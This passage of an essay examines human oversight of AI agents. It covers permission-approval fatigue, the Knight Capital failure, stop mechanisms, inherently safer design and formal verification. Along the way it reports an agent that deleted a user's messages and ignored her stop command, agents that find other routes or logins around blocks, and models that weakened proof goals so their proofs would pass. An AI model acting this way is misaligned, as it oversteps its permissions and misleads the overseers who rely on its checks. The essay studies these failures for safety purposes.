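Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

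An automatic check built by Anthropic blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Engineers may well be more careful with their own data, but the gap is very large. A person also added little as a second check. Testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

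People without a software background did better in a different experiment, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of those seven, or 32 per cent excluding a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Just over a third let the assistant read private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

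Yan's participants may have been more careful because the prompts described each action in plain language. Even so, they averaged only about eight seconds on each one.

Another group in the same study wrote standing rules in advance, which should have spared them repeated decisions. They chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of the rules. When the assistant then asked about actions they had not requested, they approved two-thirds of them. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a company cannot judge its oversight by asking the people doing it whether they feel in control.

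Asking people less often, about larger decisions, looks more promising. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so designers should also be careful about what software learns from them.

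For work that needs constant review, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, splitting long jobs into shifts, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the output they approve. These measures address fatigue directly but require more staff, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive.

### Knight Capital: a repair that made things worse

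Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its staff spent 45 minutes trying to find and fix. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. The firm settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight, which still held a program the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old program on, so on that server, orders meant for the new software started the old program. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that stopped the old program when an order was complete, and they never retested the program, so it kept sending orders.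 Knight's system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Staff had a chance to notice the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old program, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring tool also lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the account's limits.

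Then the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault, and those seven servers began to run it too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island who cut back the cooling water, the team took a standard step that was right for a different fault.

Knight's staff could have limited the loss without finding the cause, because disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the orders whatever was producing them. Each minute of delay cost the firm about $10 million on average. The SEC criticised Knight for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. If a response is safe for every likely fault, staff can use it before diagnosing the fault, so the inequality no longer includes diagnosis time.

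Someone who disconnects a whole firm may also be held responsible for a false alarm, which is a strong reason to hesitate. Aircraft carriers avoid this problem by never punishing a sailor who stops a landing unnecessarily. A company can go further and make the first stop automatic, as exchanges do with trading pauses. Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had linked the limit to the software that sent orders, so it could not stop them.

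### Commands that do not take effect

A stop command typed to an AI agent is just more text in the model's input. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop has to work outside the model, for example by ending the program that runs the agent or cancelling the agent's login. Even then, other copies may be running, and another company's computer may carry out a command it has already received.

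Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. They distinguish failures where nobody intervened in time from those where an intervention or handover went wrong, because the user could have done different things in each case. All 12 kinds occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. How much control people had depended on both the model and how the company had set up the agent.

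Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between doing everything themselves and handing over the whole task. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests one such control, which would let a user rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. Without it, a user who refuses one way of deleting a file may have to refuse several more, because some agents look for another route whenever something blocks them.

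### Agents that repair things first

Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when an online service breaks, and to call a person only if the agents cannot fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, attributes this proposal to Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects it to work in many cases, but in August he forecast that agents would one day encounter a fault they could not handle and make it worse by trying to repair it before anyone called for help. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

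When AI agents try to repair a fault, they can reduce the time people have to fix it and increase the time they need. Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 60 minutes, and people need 35 minutes to diagnose and fix it. If agents try repairs for the first 20 minutes, and their changes add 15 minutes to the diagnosis, people will need 50 minutes but have only 40.

This is a forecast, but Knight's staff did much the same thing without AI. The counterargument is that agents that fix most faults within seconds prevent many outages that people would have been too slow to stop. A company can keep much of that benefit by alerting a person as soon as the agents start work, limiting how many repairs they can try, and having a switch that suspends their access. Claude Code already has a limit of this kind. It returns to manual approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row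 or twenty in a session. Bainbridge's problem of lost practice would remain, because people would see only the faults the agents couldn't fix.

### What operators prevent

All these cases come from records of failure, which make operators look less reliable than they are. The physician Richard Cook observes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that most developing failures never become accidents, because designed safeguards stop most of them and practitioners usually stop those that get through. If operators stop 99 out of every 100 failures that get past the safeguards, investigators will see only the remaining one and may conclude that people are the weak point, even though removing the operators would lead to a hundred times as many accidents.

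Cook gives no count of the accidents that operators prevent, but a case from 1983 illustrates his point. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at about even and told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. In Cook's terms this was a gamble, like everything practitioners do under uncertainty. Another officer might have decided differently, but a fully automatic system would have passed on the alarm.

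Cook's practitioners, however, constantly adapt the system, for example by moving resources to where they expect trouble. Someone who only clicks "allow" has much less contact with the work and may not develop the same feel for it. Experience with agents seems to change how people supervise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. These users may be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent, though frequent interruptions do not prove that they interrupt at the right moments.

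Li and colleagues go further and argue that any AI system that serves human purposes structurally requires human judgement. Their argument has two steps. First, because monitors that read only a system's own record can miss drift, some information has to come from outside. A false citation, for example, may look perfect on the page, and only a search for the cited paper will expose it. Second, the authority to decide what the goal is and when it may change has to come from people or their institutions.

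The first step does not require a person, because software can search for a paper, and Li and colleagues accept that routine checks can be automatic. The second step is convincing, but it concerns who sets the goal. It supports a permanent role for people in deciding which actions are dangerous, without showing that they are good at catching those actions as they happen.

In Li and colleagues' formula, the chance that an error gets through depends heavily on how many errors each check corrects. They consider a task of 100 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and a check every 13 steps that corrects 99 per cent of errors. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 per cent. If the checks corrected only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the same formula would give about 99 per cent. This is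 only a rough comparison, because reviewing a stretch of work is different from spotting one bad command, but a checkpoint clearly gives little protection if the person at it is inattentive.

### Who takes the blame

A person who cannot really stop a failure may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this role the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the blame placed on the operators at Three Mile Island.

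The idea explains why a company might keep a human in the loop who adds little safety. If an employee approves every command, the company can call any accident a human error. Blaming the employee also makes the system harder to improve, because retraining one person is cheaper than redesigning the prompts that misled them. The remedy is to match responsibility to power. Li and colleagues hold that whoever signs off on a system's work needs the evidence, the time and the authority to act on it. Courts can also refuse to let a company shift the blame. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument.

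Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of the four conditions into law for "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a decision. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar control. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

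Article 14's main weakness is that it sets no minimum time for a person to respond, so a stop button might satisfy its wording even if nobody could use it in time. The bank in the lending example would need more than a stop button, because it would also have to compare results over many months. The Act does not apply to purely military systems such as Patriot, and an ordinary company's coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

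Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Premise 5 does not hold where an agent can stop safely at any moment and takes few enough dangerous actions for a person to consider each one properly. Many office and coding agents could work this way with a modest loss of speed. The premise still holds where a failure unfolds faster than a person can judge it, or where stopping is itself dangerous. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

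## Removing the hazard: restricted systems and formal proof

Bainbridge's last resort was not to build the process at all. A milder option, used in the chemical industry, is to build the plant without the dangerous part. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* says a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, inspired the idea. In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic materials. Engineers now call his approach inherently safer design.

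The gas that escaped at Bhopal was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used in a later one. According to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*, storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the gas as it was made, a burst pipe could have released only a few kilograms at worst, whereas a leaking storage tank could release a hundred tons. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated such stocks.

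An overview of the method from AIChE (2012), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sorts safety measures into four kinds, which have rough counterparts for an AI agent:

| Kind of measure | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Use a harmless ingredient, or keep very little of a harmful one | Give the agent no connection to the live database |
| Passive | Build a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction | Keep old versions of the data in another building |
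| Active | Install sprinklers and automatic shutdowns | Run a monitor that blocks suspicious commands |
| Procedural | Train operators and write rules for them | Have an engineer approve each command |

Kroll and colleagues complain that AI research neglects the first row. AIChE warns that removing one hazard can increase another, and that some hazards cannot be removed because the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with petrol's flammability.

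In an inherently safer plant, nobody can defeat the safety feature without changing the process itself. This standard is hard for AI systems to meet, because a user can often add a missing connection in minutes.

### Leaving out a capability or a connection

A developer can train a model on a narrow range of data so that it never learns anything dangerous. For example, a model trained only to find tumours in chest scans cannot break into a computer. Users would find it very hard to restore the hazard, because they would have to train a different model. However, the model can only find tumours, which is a large loss for a company that wants one model for many jobs.

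Leaving out a connection sacrifices less and is easier to reverse. If OpenAI had run its July tests on machines with no outside connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, though the company would have had to give up any exercise that needed the internet. Someone also has to make sure the connection is missing, as Anthropic's tests showed.

Another option is to have simple software that people can check perform the dangerous step instead of the model. In a hospital, a model might read a patient's notes and suggest a dose, while a short program calculates the highest safe dose and blocks anything higher. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which researchers extract part of what a model has learned and turn it into formally verified code, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. The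 resulting code lacks any ability that nobody can write as a program. For example, a physicist can usually program a method they have discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

The hospital could restore the hazard by letting the model control the pump directly. Safeguards built into hardware are harder to undo. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, whoever or whatever sends the order.

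### A system that predicts without acting

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals of its own. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would do nothing except estimate probabilities. If an engineer asked whether a software update would break the payment service, it might answer "3 per cent".

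*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might achieve this. The training data would separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". The model would then learn to explain why people write things, including lies and threats, rather than to write them itself. Training would also never reward the model for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

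They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such answers. These arguments are plausible but are not measurements, and part of the design is still a list of requirements without a finished method.

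A predictor can also influence what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run, while a forecast that it will survive may calm its customers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that both forecasts would come true, so a predictor scored on accuracy could in principle pick whichever suited it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that the model trains only on a fixed set of data, so it is not rewarded for steering events. Where several forecasts would come true, rules that people can inspect would choose between them. This addresses the model's incentive, but the bank's customers still react to the forecast, so the feedback loop remains.

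Users of a predictor lose the ability to have it do tasks such as booking a flight or repairing a server, but they can get this back fairly easily. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and have other software carry out the answers. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built this way, deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes.

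In the proposed defence, a Scientist AI estimates the chance that an answer or action will cause harm and withholds it if the chance is too high. This is an active safeguard that users can switch off. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Removing the goals may make the model inherently safer, but not whatever people build around it.

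### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to provide a guarantee, because testing can only sample the situations a system will face. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

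For a DNA synthesiser, the world model would relate DNA sequences to disease. The specification would rule out sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the verifier would check that the risk from each order stayed below a set limit.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe within the model, the chance that it is safe in reality is at least

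(1 − ε)^n

If the world model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is right throughout a 1,000-step plan is about 90 per cent. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to about 37 per cent, even if the proof contains no mistake. Proponents of this approach therefore want the system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and hand over to a trusted backup when it finds them.

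### A gateway that cannot lose a table

The proposal is easiest to carry out where the relevant world is small. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the software that carries out an agent's commands, not the model itself. Their proof assumes that the model may issue any command the software accepts, in any order, so it holds even if the model is careless, hostile or extremely intelligent. They applied this method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The verified version lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, use only the tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps.

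The same method could protect a company's database. Suppose an agent has no login of its own and can reach the data only through a gateway, which keeps two lists. L contains the live tables, and S is meant to contain only tables that have an up-to-date stored copy. The gateway accepts four commands that change anything:

- Create: add a table with an unused name to L.
- Copy: store a copy of a live table and add the table to S.
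- Write: change a live table and remove it from S, because any stored copy is now out of date.
- Delete: remove a table from L if it is in S, and refuse otherwise.

The company wants to prove that every table ever created is always in L, in S or in both, and that every table in S has an up-to-date copy. Both properties are true at the start because there are no tables. Suppose both are true before some command. Create puts the new table in L and doesn't change S. Copy adds a table to S only after storing a fresh copy of it. Write makes any stored copy out of date, but it also takes the table out of S, and the table stays in L. Delete takes a table out of L only if it is in S, and doesn't change the stored copy. So both properties are true after any one command, and by induction they are true after any number of commands.

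If the programmer had forgotten to remove changed tables from S, the proof of the second property would have failed at "write", because S could contain a table whose copy was out of date. The agent could have copied a table, changed it and then deleted it, losing the changes, and testers might never have tried that sequence.

A proof of this kind also protects against the search for gaps that made the Hugging Face attack possible. Because no sequence of commands can delete a table without a copy, an agent will not find one even if it tries a million sequences.

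But the proof leaves out a great deal:

- Other routes to the data. An agent that finds another login, as PocketOS's did, can go round the gateway.
- Hardware. One failed disk can destroy a table and its copy together. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines underneath.
- Timing. The proof assumes that commands run one at a time. If two run at once, a change could arrive after the gateway checks the copy and before it deletes the table.
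- What counts as a copy. An empty file might count, as might a copy on the same volume as the original, like PocketOS's ordinary backups.
- Other kinds of damage. The agent could overwrite every row of a table with blanks. The table would still be in L, so both properties would hold, but the data would be gone.

The company can close some of these gaps by removing other logins, making the gateway process one command at a time and keeping every old version of a table, but someone has to think of each problem first. Moon and Varshney add that the guarantee weakens as the list of commands gets broader. If one of the commands is "run any code", the proof guarantees almost nothing.

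### The falling price of proof

Engineers have known for decades how to verify software but have rarely done it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the effort of writing proofs by hand. AI has removed much of that effort. Many of the new proofs use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

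VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of programming problems with specifications and solutions. When given both, GPT-5.5, the best model at the time, proved the solution correct on its first attempt for only 14 per cent of the problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the 1,325 theorems needed for all 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The results are not directly comparable because the later one used Lean and allowed repeated attempts. But Opus 5.5 also tried the 50 problems with the longest proofs in the original format and failed on only one.

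These are short programs. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of code, some of it experimental, for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They put the cost at a few dollars a line. Early in the project, one layer of one algorithm took them about six months. An AI agent now takes about a week to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Better tools account for part of the speedup.

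The work also exposed real bugs. One function was meant to compare two lists of numbers without revealing anything about them, but it shifted a value by 8 bits instead of 16, so it could return a value that depended on a secret.

Proof checkers have bugs too. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Someone then tested a verified zlib with many unusual inputs, and kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that this exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. According to figures quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the zlib code itself and two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

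In July, Lean's release notes (2026) reported a kernel flaw that could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw but had a different one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows another Lean bug making a bogus proof look valid. Developers have fixed both Lean bugs, and running several independent checkers gives some protection against future bugs. These flaws are a much smaller worry than a wrong specification, because an accidental error in a proof is unlikely to trigger an obscure bug in the checker.

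### Stating the right property

Making proofs easy to produce doesn't help much if they prove the wrong thing. SymCrypt implements published standards, so people could compare its specification with them almost line by line. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that models added unsound assumptions or weakened the goal to get proofs through, so people had to review every important theorem statement carefully.

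Without a standard the task is harder. On VeriContest, a set of self-contained puzzles, GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate specification from a plain description for 48 per cent of problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. Verification based on them can give false assurance. Moon and Varshney saw this happen in one test. The AI writing the specification had no suitable place to record one of the agent's actions, so it left a field empty. This made a safety rule about that field automatically true, and the verifier approved a system that nobody was checking.

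Some harms have no agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system might avoid every topic on the list and still do harm.

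Their main reply is that the whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding conflicts between them. This is a good answer for cars and robots, where the harm is physical and fairly easy to describe, but it is less convincing for advice, lending or persuasion.

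Critics also object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI dangerous enough to carry out complex plans reliably must itself have an accurate model of the world, so such a model is possible.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

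The second reply is the weakest, because a guarantee has to cover every way into a company's network, while an attacker needs to understand only one. The third is a fair defence against people who prefer testing, but the assumptions may still be false. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, but this is still mostly a plan.

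Allowing for uncertainty can limit what an AI is able to do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people, who are too complex to predict, by listing everything they might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. A robot arm could meet that standard by stopping whenever someone comes near, but a chatbot could hardly say anything, because somebody might misuse almost any answer.

Some mathematicians have found limits on safety verification that more computing power can't remove. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a similar limit for any sound verification system. But a company doesn't need to certify every safe program. It can choose to run only those it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that would have done no harm. The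 theorems therefore limit a verified system's usefulness more than its safety.

Kroll and colleagues' objection is closer to Perrow's. They argue that proving each component correct shows nothing about how the components interact. That is true of separate proofs, but one proof can cover several components and the connections between them. For example, Ho and colleagues proved that one SymCrypt algorithm correctly uses another. But no proof can cover an interaction missing from its model, just as a proof about the pipes of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would not have covered a sunken wreck.

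### Which accidents engineers can exclude

Engineers can make an accident impossible, subject to the assumptions of the proof, if the harm can only happen through a small set of commands and a program can tell which of them are dangerous. Both conditions hold for deleting data without a copy, paying more than a fixed limit, exceeding a maximum dose and sending files to an unapproved address. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that formal verification can secure large parts of the systems around AI, though it cannot eliminate every risk.

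In those cases premise 5 is false. An agent that must copy a table before deleting it is nearly as useful as one that can delete it without a copy, and the proof may cost very little. This is consistent with Perrow's theory, because the gateway removes the dangerous action instead of managing a system that still contains it.

The premise holds for an agent that is valuable because it can do almost anything. The power to run any code makes the agent both useful and dangerous, as flammability does for petrol, and making proofs easier to produce does not change that. Restricting such an agent to four commands would make it safe but remove most of its benefit, which is the exception that premise 5 allows.

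Some agents may not need that power. Kletz observed that designers had usually given no conscious thought to how much hazardous material a plant held and had accepted whatever the design called for. He expected that when they tried to reduce the amount, they would often succeed. A company that gives its agent a general command line because that is the default setting has not yet tried to reduce what the agent can do.
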